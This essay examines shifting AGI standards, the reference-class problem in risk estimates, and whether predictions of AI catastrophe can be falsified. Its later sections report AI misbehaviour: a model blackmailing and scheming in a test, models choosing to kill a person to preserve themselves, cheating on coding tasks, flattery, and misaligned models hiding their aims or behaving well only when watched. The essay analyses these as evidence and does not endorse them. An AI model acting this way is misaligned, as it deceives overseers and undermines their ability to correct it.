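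A standard can be too low even if nobody has lowered it. In September, the consultancy Forrester declared that AGI had arrived but was "barely competent", using criteria it had published in August 2025. Those criteria define AGI as software that pursues goals autonomously across domains, but they also describe a first stage, "competent AGI", which works within a specific domain under close supervision. Forrester judged that Astra met the description of the first stage, although Astra lost what it learned in a session when the session ended. Forrester didn't change its criteria after Astra's release. But a system that needs close supervision in one domain doesn't fit the general definition, so the headline "AGI Has Arrived" is an overstatement by Forrester's own criteria.

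### The charge against Gary Marcus

In the same article, Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts the other way. Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which sets the standard at a well-educated adult and complains that AGI has become "a constantly moving goalpost". After Huang's declaration, Forrester wrote, Marcus shifted the debate to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people.

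The dates support Marcus. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed on the ten tasks at the end of 2024, about ten months before the definition appeared and well before anyone had seen Astra. On 3 September, three days before Huang's post, Marcus also wrote that it would be good to see whether Astra could make progress on any of the tasks, and that as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded at one.

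Astra also had not passed the standard that he supposedly abandoned. The 2025 definition counts only a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-5, the best model listed on its website shortly before Astra's release, scored only 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. Forrester himself observed that Astra's learning ends with the session, which suggests that memory could still be a weak point. Someone would have to run the full set of tests on Astra to find out.

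Marcus has used at least one other standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records that in 2022 he asked for a single system that could succeed at three or more of five tasks. One task was Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 2025 definition leaves out physical skills, so the standard became easier in that respect.

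Part of Forrester's charge still holds. The 2025 definition describes the abilities of an educated individual and excludes a superhuman combination of everyone's skills. If some of the ten tasks in the bet are beyond almost every educated adult, a system could meet the definition and fail at those tasks. Marcus could then choose whichever of the two standards gave the answer he preferred. He could prevent this by stating now which one decides whether a system is AGI. The charge will be tested if a system scores 100% on the 2025 definition and he responds by pointing to the bet.

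### When a new standard is fair

Raising a standard can be the right response to a passed test. A driving school whose pupils memorise the examiner's route should change the route, because the test was only a proxy for driving well. Its case for the change would be stronger if it had warned about memorisation before the pupils passed. The new test must also be possible to pass. "Drive an unannounced route without a serious fault" meets this condition, but "show that you are truly a driver" doesn't.

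ARC Prize's caution about Astra satisfies most of these requirements. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and its puzzle games test only a small part of that ability. It identified this gap before seeing Astra's results, warning when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a saturated score would not prove AGI. In September it explained the gap in more detail, saying that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is open-ended.

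ARC Prize also reported that one of its expectations had failed for frontier AI, and it did not redefine efficiency to make the expectation hold. Before the launch, it had expected AI to need more moves than people even on the games AI solved. It tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of moves among those who completed each level as the human baseline. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than this baseline on 96% of levels.

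ARC Prize is considering replacing its old standard with tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, but it hasn't yet published a threshold for either. It also designs harder benchmarks as AI advances. If every solved benchmark leads to a harder one, no score can disprove the claim "this is not yet AGI."

In December 2024, François Chollet, who created the series, proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Finding one such task would show that a system isn't AGI, but if a search fails, people can always say it should continue. A limit on the search, such as a year's work by a named team, would make it possible to tell when the condition had been met.

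The same requirements apply to anyone who lowers a standard. It can be reasonable to leave physical skill out of a definition of AGI, as the 2025 definition did before any system had come close to meeting it. A company has a much weaker case if it drops the requirement the week its own model fails a test of physical skill. Aguilera Briones therefore asks who has the authority to revise a definition, and whether they profit from the outcome.

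## Comparison groups that shift

People can keep an indicator's definition and threshold fixed and still change the verdict by changing what they compare AI with. They judge how likely AI is to cause a disaster from what similar technologies did, and they judge how good a system is at a job by comparing it with people. In both cases, someone has to choose which technologies or people to include. The indicator becomes unfalsifiable if the people using it can change that choice after seeing the result.

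### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of cases someone compares a new case to when judging what is normal or probable. Suppose 4% of drivers in a city crash each year, but 9% of those under 25 do, and only 3% of those who own a certain small car. A 22-year-old who owns that car belongs to all three classes, and the figures don't settle which one an insurer should use. Narrowing the class to drivers who share every known feature doesn't help, because it eventually shrinks to one person with no record. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class.

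*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that the problem of choosing a reference class affects other accounts of probability as well as frequentism, which defines probability as how often something happens within a class. People who treat probability as a degree of belief can avoid the problem by requiring only that beliefs be consistent with one another, but that permits almost any probability. If they also require beliefs to match observed frequencies, they have to choose which frequencies to use.

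Hájek suggests treating all probabilities as conditional. The driver then has one chance of crashing given their age and another given their car, and neither has to be the true one. He concedes that this doesn't settle which should guide a decision. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) even denies that the reference class problem is real. But an insurer still has to charge one premium, and a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI disaster.

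*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who predicts many cases at once, as insurers do, but can't solve it for an individual case. A forecast of whether AI will destroy humanity is about an individual case, so by this argument the methods can't solve the problem for it.

### How the class determines the number

Laplace's rule of succession turns a record of past cases into a probability for the next one. If an event happened in s of n cases, the rule gives it a probability of

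(s + 1) / (n + 2)

in the next case. The rule assumes that the cases are independent and that every underlying rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone saw them. Suppose that none of the technologies comparable to AI has caused a global disaster.

With 10 comparable technologies: 1 / 12 ≈ 8%

With 100 comparable technologies: 1 / 102 ≈ 1%

Two people can agree about the history of every technology and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of eight, because one of them counts more technologies as comparable to AI. If someone thinks no earlier technology is comparable, n is zero and the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from the rule's starting assumption.

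A real estimate shows the same effect. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, looked for past inventions that an observer might have feared would cause human extinction. Counting them by category gave a 4.5% chance of extinction within ten years of such an invention, and counting them individually gave 0.5%. The formula was 1 / (2n + 2), so these figures imply about 10 categories and 91 inventions. Laplace's rule, which starts from a different assumption, would give 8% and 1% for the same counts.

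Freitas-Groff also compared AI with an intelligent species that displaces others. Half of all megafauna species (the largest animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so the figure is 50% if the comparison group is humans alone. The average is much lower if the group is all eight species of great ape, because Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven.

| Reference class | Estimate |
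|---|---|
| Humans: share of megafauna species lost | 50% |
| Great apes: the same loss averaged over 8 species | 6.25% |
| Primates: the same loss averaged over 450 species | 0.11% |
| Threatening inventions, counted by category | 4.5% |
| Threatening inventions, counted singly | 0.5% |

Sceptics often compare warnings about AI with past technology scares, such as Victorian doctors' speculation that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. This comparison group is large and its record is reassuring if it includes every such scare, but it is nearly empty if it includes only warnings of human extinction from many experts in the field.

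The choice of unit matters for forecasts of progress too. If each year without AGI counts as one failed attempt, Laplace's rule gives a chance of m / (n + m + 1) that it arrives in the next m years after n failures. In 2021, counting from 1956, when AI research began, would have given AGI a 19% chance of arriving by 2036 (15 / 81), while counting from the beginning of civilisation, 10,000 years ago, would have given it 0.15%. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* summarises a report by Tom Davidson that refined this method and arrived at 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%. The starting date matters less in Davidson's report because it also measures effort by researchers' time and computing power. Even if the count starts 10,000 years ago, a large share of both falls in the coming decades.

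### Electricity or the bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy because electricity, computing and the internet did. In *AGI is not a milestone*, they add that comparing AI with nuclear weapons reliably leads people to wrong predictions. Either side in an argument about AI's danger could cite the bomb, since governments built weapons that can destroy cities but have not used one in war since 1945.

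Narayanan and Kapoor are stricter about estimates of extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, because none of them bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Tetlock is more hopeful about finding reference classes for events that look unique. He points out that a Greek exit from the euro would have been a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement and a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction by AI resembles past events much less than a Greek exit would have.

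Narayanan and Kapoor can consistently use a comparison group for one question and reject any for the other. Electricity and computing spread slowly for reasons that may well apply to AI, such as the need to retrain workers and reorganise companies. But their opponents dispute this similarity. If AI transformed most industries within five years, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to count that as evidence against the comparison, rather than conclude that AI had never been like electricity.

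### Changing the class after bad news

Either side can protect its estimate by moving cases in or out of the comparison group. Suppose a sceptic counts 100 harmless technologies and puts the risk of the next one causing a disaster at 1%. If it does cause one, the estimate should rise to 1.9% (2 / 103). The sceptic can keep it at 1% by calling the disaster sabotage, and therefore not a case of a technology going wrong. A believer who started with 10 harmless technologies and a risk of 8% should lower the estimate to 4.5% (1 / 22) after ten powerful AI systems do no harm, but can keep it at 8% by saying that those systems were too weak to be comparable.

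Both replies might be right. We can test them fairly by checking whether each person applies the new rule to the old cases too. If sabotage doesn't count as a failure of the technology, the sceptic should also exclude any technologies that were safe only because nobody tried to sabotage them. A believer who excludes weak AI systems should check whether the original ten technologies were any more powerful than those systems.

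### Reference class tennis

Members of the forum LessWrong argued in 2010 about how to classify an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. A user called taw grouped it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world and said that none of them had ever come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared it with four earlier jumps in the rate of growth, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He estimated from the pattern of these jumps that the next one would make the economy double every week or two.

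In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky called this exchange "reference class tennis" and added a class of his own, the origin of life and the beginning of human design. He complained that every outcome would have a class to match. If one AI suddenly improved itself, people could compare it to the origin of life; if the whole economy sped up, to farming; and if nothing happened, to a failed prophecy. This objection is strong against anyone who picks the class after seeing the outcome, but weaker against taw and Hanson, who had committed in advance to classes that implied different futures.

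The argument was also about the "outside view", which means forecasting from the record of similar cases while ignoring the details of the present one. Experiments support it for everyday tasks. In one, students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar tasks in the past. Yudkowsky accepted this result because the earlier essays resembled the new one as closely as they resembled each other. He denied that it gave any support to extrapolating from animal brains and farming to AI.

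Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion, and that the outside view differs from detailed reasoning only by degree. Both rely on abstractions, and he thought people should compare the track records of those abstractions, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accepted that this would yield only weak, vague predictions, such as that some AI would "eventually" improve itself explosively in one place. That prediction avoids the problem with reference classes, but it has no date, so nothing could refute it.

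Forum members later complained that people were using "the outside view" to mean much more than reference classes, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and even the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. The experiments on essays don't support all of these methods, but the shared name makes them look equally well tested. One member proposed dropping the phrase and naming the method instead. Others thought it would be enough to ask "which outside view?", and worried that people who gave up bad comparisons would replace them with detailed arguments that were even worse.

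The word "the" in "the outside view" is also misleading, because it suggests there is only one. *Multitudinous outside views* points out that choosing a reference class requires a prior idea of which events are similar. Someone who says "the outside view puts the risk at 1%" has already chosen a class and should say which one.

### Better than which humans?

The comparison group can also be a group of people. In "AI translates better than humans", "humans" could mean the median adult, a professional translator, the best translator in the world or a translator with a dictionary and software. Most adults can't translate Finnish into Portuguese at all, so even a poor program would beat the median adult. Definitions of AGI differ in the same way, with Hendrycks's team choosing a well-educated adult and Google DeepMind the median person.

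METR's 2025 paper on time horizons shows how much the choice of comparison group can matter. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's regular maintainers to fix some of the same problems in METR's code. At that ratio, a problem that takes a maintainer one hour would take a contractor 5 to 18 hours. A model that solved it would meet the standard "AI can do two hours of work" if the work is measured by contractors' time, but not if it is measured by maintainers' time.

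Whether Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness beats human performance also depends on which humans it is compared with. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If the games in Astra's test were about equally hard for people, Astra beat the average tester but would have lost to one who scored 80%.

The same is true of ARC Prize's finding that Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them. Comparing Astra with the best player on each level could lower the 96% but not raise it. Counting people who never finished as needing unlimited moves could raise it but not lower it.

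A human with tools is an even less stable standard, because the tools keep improving. If people may use the AI system under test, they can submit its answers unchanged, and the system can at best tie with them. The claim "AI will never beat a human who uses AI" is therefore close to unfalsifiable, although it would be false if someone using the system made its answers worse.

Evaluators can also change the tasks. Suppose an AI system beats people at 70 tasks out of 100. If the evaluators replace 50 of those 70 with tasks it fails, its score drops to 20% even though the system hasn't changed. Harder tests are useful for measuring progress, but scores from the two lists are not directly comparable.

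### Work that moves

OpenAI's definition of AGI compares AI with people at "most economically valuable work", and that work changes as AI improves. *AGI is not a milestone* calls humans "a moving target", because they will move to tasks that AI has not yet automated.

Suppose an economy has 100 jobs. AI learns to do 40 of them better than people, and the 40 workers move to new kinds of work that it can't do. It then masters 20 more of the original jobs and 20 of the new ones, and people move again. AI now outperforms people at most of the original jobs, 60 out of 100. But if the list is updated to include only the jobs people hold at the time, the share that AI does better never rises above 40%, and it returns to zero after each move.

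A sceptic who always uses the current list of jobs can deny that AGI has arrived for as long as people keep finding other work. A believer can use an old list to claim that it has arrived too easily. Most people worked on farms in 1800, so tractors and other machines would have gone a long way towards passing a test based on that year's jobs before anyone built a computer. A forecast therefore needs a list from a stated year, preferably the year of the forecast, and a deadline close enough that the list still describes the economy reasonably well.

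### Naming the rivals in advance

Forecasters have to choose a class, but they can do so before the result is known and show what the other choices would have given. Freitas-Groff did much of this, publishing the estimates under each class, the reasons for and against using it, and a spreadsheet where readers can change the weights. Replying to the complaint about tennis, Freitas-Groff argued that some classes are more plausible than others, and that listing them shows which ones someone must rely on to reach a high or low figure. On these estimates, the case for a high risk of extinction depends heavily on what humans did to other animals.

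An average would hide this, and its value would depend on the type of average used. For extinction within fifty years, Freitas-Groff's weighted arithmetic mean was about 3.8%. With the same classes and weights, the geometric mean, which very small estimates pull down much further, was about 0.03%. Readers therefore need the separate results, along with a rule for assigning future cases to classes. An evaluation can likewise report separate scores against the median adult, specialists, and specialists with tools, all on the same tasks.

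Forecasters can then test rival comparison groups on events that come sooner than a catastrophe or AGI. Someone who compares AI with electricity should expect it to spread slowly over the next ten years, while someone who compares it with the arrival of farming or industry should expect economic growth to jump at some point. If both assign probabilities to the growth rate for each of those years, the actual growth rates will gradually provide evidence for one comparison over the other.

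## Whether predictions of AI catastrophe can be refuted

Critics say that predictions of AI catastrophe have no early test, whereas growth figures can test a comparison between AI and electricity within a few years. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, called the belief in an AI catastrophe unscientific. He asked what its testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know that they were getting close to the danger.

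### The charge, step by step

Andreessen left these as questions. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, turned them into an argument against the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The argument has five steps:

1. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very unlike those of people, and will kill everyone as a side effect once they are powerful enough.
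2. Nobody needs to produce an unfriendly superintelligence to support this theory, but it does need some evidence.
3. A theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence, and none about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable".
4. The theory in the book is of this kind, because its defenders explain what today's models do only after the fact.
5. The theory's predictions are therefore not credible.

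Barnett and his co-authors founded Mechanize, a company that aims eventually to automate all valuable work, so they have a financial interest in fast AI progress. When readers on the Effective Altruism Forum raised this, others pointed out that MIRI pays Yudkowsky and Soares with money from donors who fear AI. Barnett added that he had formed his views before he planned to start a company. Such interests are a good reason to check each step of the arguments, but they don't make any step false.

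Step 3 is sound if "functionally" means "in practice". A superintelligence that left people alive could falsify the claim in the book's title, but nobody can run that test today. Even if someone could, a defender might deny that the system was superintelligent, and the title sets no time limit for the deaths.

Step 4 is more doubtful, because the essay contradicts it. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would "most naturally predict" that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which rarely happens. They also argue that the incidents Yudkowsky and Soares cite as evidence support the opposite conclusion. If either claim is right, the theory has consequences for present systems and the evidence counts against it, so it can't be compatible with every observation.

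They could reply that the theory's defenders are at fault. They write that the result is the same whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpret their old claims or the claims were always vague. But if the old claims were vague, no reader could ever have derived a prediction from them. If the claims were clear and the defenders changed them, readers can still count the original claims as refuted.

### Six incidents

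In an online appendix to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed and schemed, and several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves in a scenario Anthropic invented. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks, Grok called itself "MechaHitler", an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and chatbots drove some users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares write that this behaviour is just what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Soares also said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that warning signs of "weird alien drives" were already appearing.

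By citing these incidents, Yudkowsky and Soares commit themselves to a test, because if misbehaviour raises the probability of their theory, its absence would have had to lower it. One participant in a LessWrong discussion argued that MIRI's researchers have grown more confident over the years, so they must have seen evidence that could have counted against their view. Another replied that a mathematician can become more confident in a theorem without observing anything. That is a fair answer to the argument about confidence, but it doesn't apply to the incidents Yudkowsky and Soares cite, because those are observations.

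How strongly the incidents support the theory depends on what else could explain them. Barnett and colleagues argue that all six involve distinctly human behavior, since Hitler was a real person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter. In a line-by-line reply, the LessWrong user S.K. points to a GPT-4o persona that kept bringing up spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit, which is hard to trace to any ordinary human motive. S.K. adds that human drives would be little reassurance anyway, given what Germans did under the Nazis.

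The "human drives" and "alien drives" theories both need more precise definitions. Language models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done. If that resemblance is enough to make a behaviour human, no observation could refute the "human drives" theory. The "alien drives" theory is equally irrefutable if any behaviour that developers didn't want counts as alien. A fair comparison would require each side to predict how a model will behave in situations that neither side has seen.

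The coding incidents also have an older explanation, which is that trained systems exploit badly designed rewards. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum recalled that researchers in 1998 trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the starting point. In 2004 a Lego robot, rewarded for staying on a track, learned to shuttle back and forth along a straight stretch. Anyone who knew these cases would expect trained systems to do this whether or not they have alien drives. Cheating on coding tasks is therefore about as likely under this more modest theory as under the alien-drives theory, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

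### When good behaviour counts for little

Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence". They argue that a model's statements that it is friendly are weak evidence about what is going on inside it, because its developers trained it to produce such statements. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could doubt anyone's friendliness in the same way. Someone who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but poisoning is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

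The comparison leaves out that AI systems are trained to please. If an employer had paid the colleague to bring cookies and rejected every batch that people disliked, the cookies would be poor evidence of generosity. Poisoning would still be implausible, but only because people have long experience of colleagues who bring food, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Barnett et al. are right, however, that weak evidence barely changes the probability of a hypothesis, so anyone who thinks catastrophe is very likely needs other grounds for that belief.

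Yudkowsky and Soares rely largely on an analogy with evolution to argue that training does not reliably give an AI the goals its developers intend. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced creatures that like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues object that natural selection acts only on the genome, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection in the network. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison, since a child raised among people who all condemn lending at interest will probably condemn it too. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that developers apply one simple rule to all those connections, which gives them little fine control. Researchers can test this part of the dispute by measuring how closely a model's behavior in unfamiliar situations follows its training.

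A test that a misaligned model (one whose aims conflict with those of its developers) would usually pass is weak, but it is still a test. Suppose a misaligned model has a 95% chance of giving a clean result and an aligned model has a 99% chance. The likelihood ratio in favour of alignment is then

0.99 / 0.95 ≈ 1.04.

If a misaligned model produces a bad result in 5% of tests and an aligned model in 1%, a bad result favours misalignment by 5 to 1. Someone who initially puts the probability of misalignment at 50% should lower it to 49% after one clean result, but raise it to 83% after one bad result. A person who treats misbehaviour as strong evidence of misalignment and good behaviour as weak evidence against it may therefore be reasoning correctly.

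If the tests are independent, clean results add up:

| Clean results in a row | Probability that the model is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 49% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 2% |

It takes about 39 clean results to offset one bad one. Someone who accepts the probabilities of 95% and 99% but still gives an estimate of 50% after a hundred independent clean results is ignoring evidence, even though each result alone is very weak evidence.

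### When every result counts as support

A model's misbehaviour and good behaviour can't both be evidence of misalignment, just as an accused person's fear and calm couldn't both be evidence of witchcraft. Someone makes this mistake if they take blackmail in a test as proof of misalignment and a spotless record as proof that the model is hiding something. The passage about noisy evidence avoids the mistake, because it treats a model's friendliness as weak evidence and doesn't claim that friendliness shows hidden malice.

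A narrower claim about concealment is true. Suppose that four in five misaligned models do not try to hide their aims and pass each test 94% of the time, while the rest conceal their aims and pass as often as aligned models. Misaligned models still pass 95% of the time on average.

| Hypothesis | Chance of passing one test | Probability before testing | Probability after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
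| Aligned | 99% | 50% | 83.0% |
| Misaligned and hiding it | 99% | 10% | 16.6% |
| Misaligned and not hiding it | 94% | 40% | 0.4% |

The clean record raises the probability of concealed misalignment from 10% to 16.6%, but lowers the total probability of misalignment from 50% to 17%. Reporting only the first change can make good behaviour look like bad news. Multiplying a hundred results as if they were independent gives 2%, which is far too confident, because a model that hides its aims in one test will hide them in the others too.

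Further passes hardly strengthen the case for alignment, because the aligned model and the concealing model pass equally often. Alignment stays five times as probable as concealment however many tests the model takes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that recent models often suspect they are being tested. This makes it easier for a misaligned model to behave well only while someone is checking.

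A different kind of test could distinguish concealing models from aligned ones. Suppose a method for inspecting a model's internal workings flagged 60% of concealing models and 5% of aligned ones. An aligned model would then be 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, times as likely to pass as a concealing one. A pass would cut the probability of concealment from about 17% to 8%, which no number of passes on ordinary tests could do.

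*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks by misaligned*, a reply to the essay from someone who puts the risk at about 10%, suggests that fully understanding a model's internals might refute the claim of concealment. The reply calls this a very high bar and notes that a pessimist could still object that future systems may be nothing like today's language models. A pessimist who plans to make that objection should say so before the model is inspected, and should then stop citing misbehaviour by language models as evidence.

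Sceptics can also have an answer for every result. Barnett and colleagues argue that AI became safer from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because OpenAI released models, observed problems and patched them. If they count each problem found as evidence that this process works, and each month without a problem as evidence that AI is safe, nothing can count against their view. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that critics first ask for evidence of dangerous behaviour, then dismiss any demonstration as a toy case that the experimenters induced. The critics are sometimes right about a particular experiment, but they should be able to describe one they would accept.

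### Untestable and false

Even if critics are right that no observation available today bears on whether superintelligence would kill everyone, the prediction could still be true. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomism, which turned out to be true even though it was unfalsifiable for most of its history, because its supporters held that atoms were far too small to detect.

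In a LessWrong discussion of when it is wrong to treat an untestable claim as false, one participant gave an example from astronomy. In about 100 billion years, distant galaxies will have passed out of view, and astronomers will see only a single merged galaxy. The hypothesis that billions of other galaxies exist will be true, but those astronomers will be unable to test it.

Another example from the same discussion imagines people who have spent their lives in a bunker. They would see things fall but never see two objects attract each other, so Newton's theory of gravity might seem untestable. Someone replied that the bunker's residents could hang up weights and measure the tiny pull between them, as Henry Cavendish did in 1798. Claims about concealed aims may similarly look untestable only because few people have tried to design the right experiment.

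Barnett and colleagues conclude that the theory is not credible, which is a weaker claim than that it is false. Their argument is strongest against high confidence in the theory. Until a theory is tested, people are left with the probability they started with, so a sensible rule from the discussion is to be suspicious of any claim that is untestable in practice but held with near certainty. For example, atomists before the twentieth century had good arguments, but those arguments didn't justify being 95% sure.

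The same rule limits arguments from possibility. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that if a person can think of a way for a model to behave well in training and then betray its developers, this is reason enough to worry that a superhuman model might do so. It is a reason to worry, but thinking of a strategy doesn't establish whether the chance is 1% or 90%.

Critics also complain that the arguments keep multiplying. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence* contains the charge that whenever someone closes off one road to extinction, another appears. A reply there points out that evidence could still change a person's probability, even if the theory were strictly unfalsifiable. Suppose there are five independent roads to catastrophe, each with a 20% chance. The total risk is

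1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

If research rules out one road, the total should fall from 67% to 1 − 0.8^4, or about 59%. A pessimist who instead invents a new road each time one is ruled out, and so stays at 67%, is not responding to the evidence, unless there is some reason the new road came to light only then.

### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky has answered the charge by saying that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, also distinguishes hard predictions from easy ones. In one example from forum members, an atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but the chance that it will last an hour is (1/2)^60, or about one in a billion billion. In another, an amateur playing the chess program Stockfish can predict that they will lose without being able to predict the program's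 moves.

The examples show that a good theory may leave many details along the way unpredicted, but not that it can leave all of them unpredicted. The theory that gives the atom's half-life also predicts that about half of a million such atoms will decay in the first minute. Amateurs expect to lose to Stockfish because chess programs have beaten so many people before. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can predict where it will be in the sky next month. People who forecast the climate of 2100 usually have forecasts for 2040 and 2070 too.

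People can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. Leonardo da Vinci reasoned that people would be able to fly because birds can, though he had no idea how aircraft would develop. Some people argue similarly that machines far more capable than people must be possible, because brains exist. But this argument supports only the claim that such machines are possible, not that they will probably kill everyone. A pessimist who expects that outcome should also predict something that would happen before it.

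S.K. offers the start of a testable prediction. No current model could survive without people or take over, S.K. writes, so a model with hostile aims would gain nothing by acting on them. If so, both sides should expect the current lack of plots, and attempts should become more common as models get closer to being able to succeed. Researchers could look for that trend. But if a defender adds that a misaligned AI will wait until it is certain to win, there is no longer a trend to look for, because nothing unusual would happen before the catastrophe.

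Yudkowsky and Soares also decline to predict that AI progress will be sudden. Their theory draws a sharp line between the time before an AI can kill everyone and the time after, but they deny that gradual progress would count against it. They compare AI to dragons, which would roast their captors once grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will spend a long period able to resist control in some situations but not in others, much as Microsoft can today. During that period, people could observe problems and correct them. If such systems existed for years and developers kept finding and fixing their faults, this would be evidence against the claim that humanity gets only one try.

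Past false alarms are weaker evidence against AI risk than sceptics often suppose. Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses the example of an elderly politician with a 4% chance of developing dementia each year. The risk is about 8% over two years and 34% over ten, and premature warnings in the first year don't reduce it. The example shows that a danger can be real despite false alarms, but the 4% comes from records of many other old people. No such records exist for superintelligence, so the example doesn't show how large the danger from AI is.

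Yudkowsky has made at least one clear prediction. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* quotes his early guess that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would arrive "no later than 2010". It did not arrive in the form he meant. The failure fits his view that dates are hard to predict, but it also gives readers a reason to doubt his judgement about technologies that don't exist yet.

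### Falsifiability as a relation between theories

A more radical reply is that no theory is unfalsifiable on its own. One participant in a LessWrong discussion of MIRI's views proposed that "X is unfalsifiable" is shorthand for "X and Y make the same predictions." If a theory of catastrophe and a theory of safety predict the same events until it is too late to act, each is as unfalsifiable as the other. A sceptic can still say that they found catastrophe unlikely to begin with and that nothing has changed their mind, but they can't use the lack of tests as an argument against catastrophe.

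Another participant objected that this changes the meaning of "falsifiable". In the usual sense, falsifiability is a property of a single theory, so one theory can be falsifiable while its rival is not. Events tomorrow could refute "Jesus will never return", but they could not refute "Jesus will return", which gives no date. A theory that allows the sky to be either green or not green excludes nothing, whatever its rivals predict. The participant suggested calling two theories "indistinguishable" when they make the same predictions.

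The defender of the new definition answered that the usual definition is too strict. Each day without a return makes a return slightly less likely. Modern theories of the universe give a tiny probability to almost any observation, yet astronomers test those theories all the time.

The objector's wording separates two useful ideas. One is whether a claim excludes anything, which anyone can check by reading the claim. The other is whether an observation favours one theory over another, which depends on both theories and is measured by the likelihood ratio. The relational reply, that evidence tests theories against each other, succeeds against a sceptic who infers that a prediction is false because it is untestable. It doesn't help a pessimist who is 90% sure of catastrophe, because if the evidence so far can't distinguish the two theories, it can't have produced that confidence.

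The same participant had another complaint. MIRI said for years that AGI was coming and would kill everyone, while most people denied both claims. As AI improved, many of them accepted that AGI was coming and then called the rest of the prediction unfalsifiable. Suppose someone had given AGI a 30% chance, and catastrophe a 50% chance if AGI came. The overall risk was

0.30 × 0.50 = 15%.

Suppose someone is unsure whether AGI will arrive but thinks there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does. If they learn that AGI is certain, their estimate of the overall risk rises to 50%, so MIRI being right about AGI's arrival should make people more worried. But their estimate of the chance of catastrophe given AGI stays at 50%. Correctly predicting that a technology will arrive is at most indirect evidence about what it will do, through what it shows about the forecaster's judgement.

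Barnett and others on his side of the argument often ask for "novel" predictions, meaning ones that other people weren't already making. This is a reasonable demand of someone who wants others' deference, since a forecaster who only repeats the common view has shown no special insight. However, novelty is a test of the forecaster, and a prediction is no less testable because many people share it.

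### Answers from the book's side

Yudkowsky's only apparent comment in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the essay was about his pay. In it, he wrote that he had changed MIRI's public mission in 2001, when he realised that AI might need to be made safe, and again in the early 2020s, when he decided that technical work would not finish in time. The comment shows that he can change his mind, but both changes made him more pessimistic, and he didn't describe an observation that would make him less so.

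S.K. came closer to naming something that would refute the book's argument. S.K. wrote that rejecting it would require one of three things to be true: that immensely powerful AI is impossible, that developers can make it safe by testing weaker systems, or that safe aims carry over easily from one system to the next. Researchers can already gather evidence on the third by training one model and checking whether its successors keep what it learned.

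S.K. also cites *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company's AI systems become hostile over several generations. *AI 2027* concedes that the first systems to automate AI research might still do most of their thinking in English that people can read and trust. It says that misalignment would then be much easier to notice and that the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". Pessimists themselves have therefore named something that people could observe before any catastrophe.

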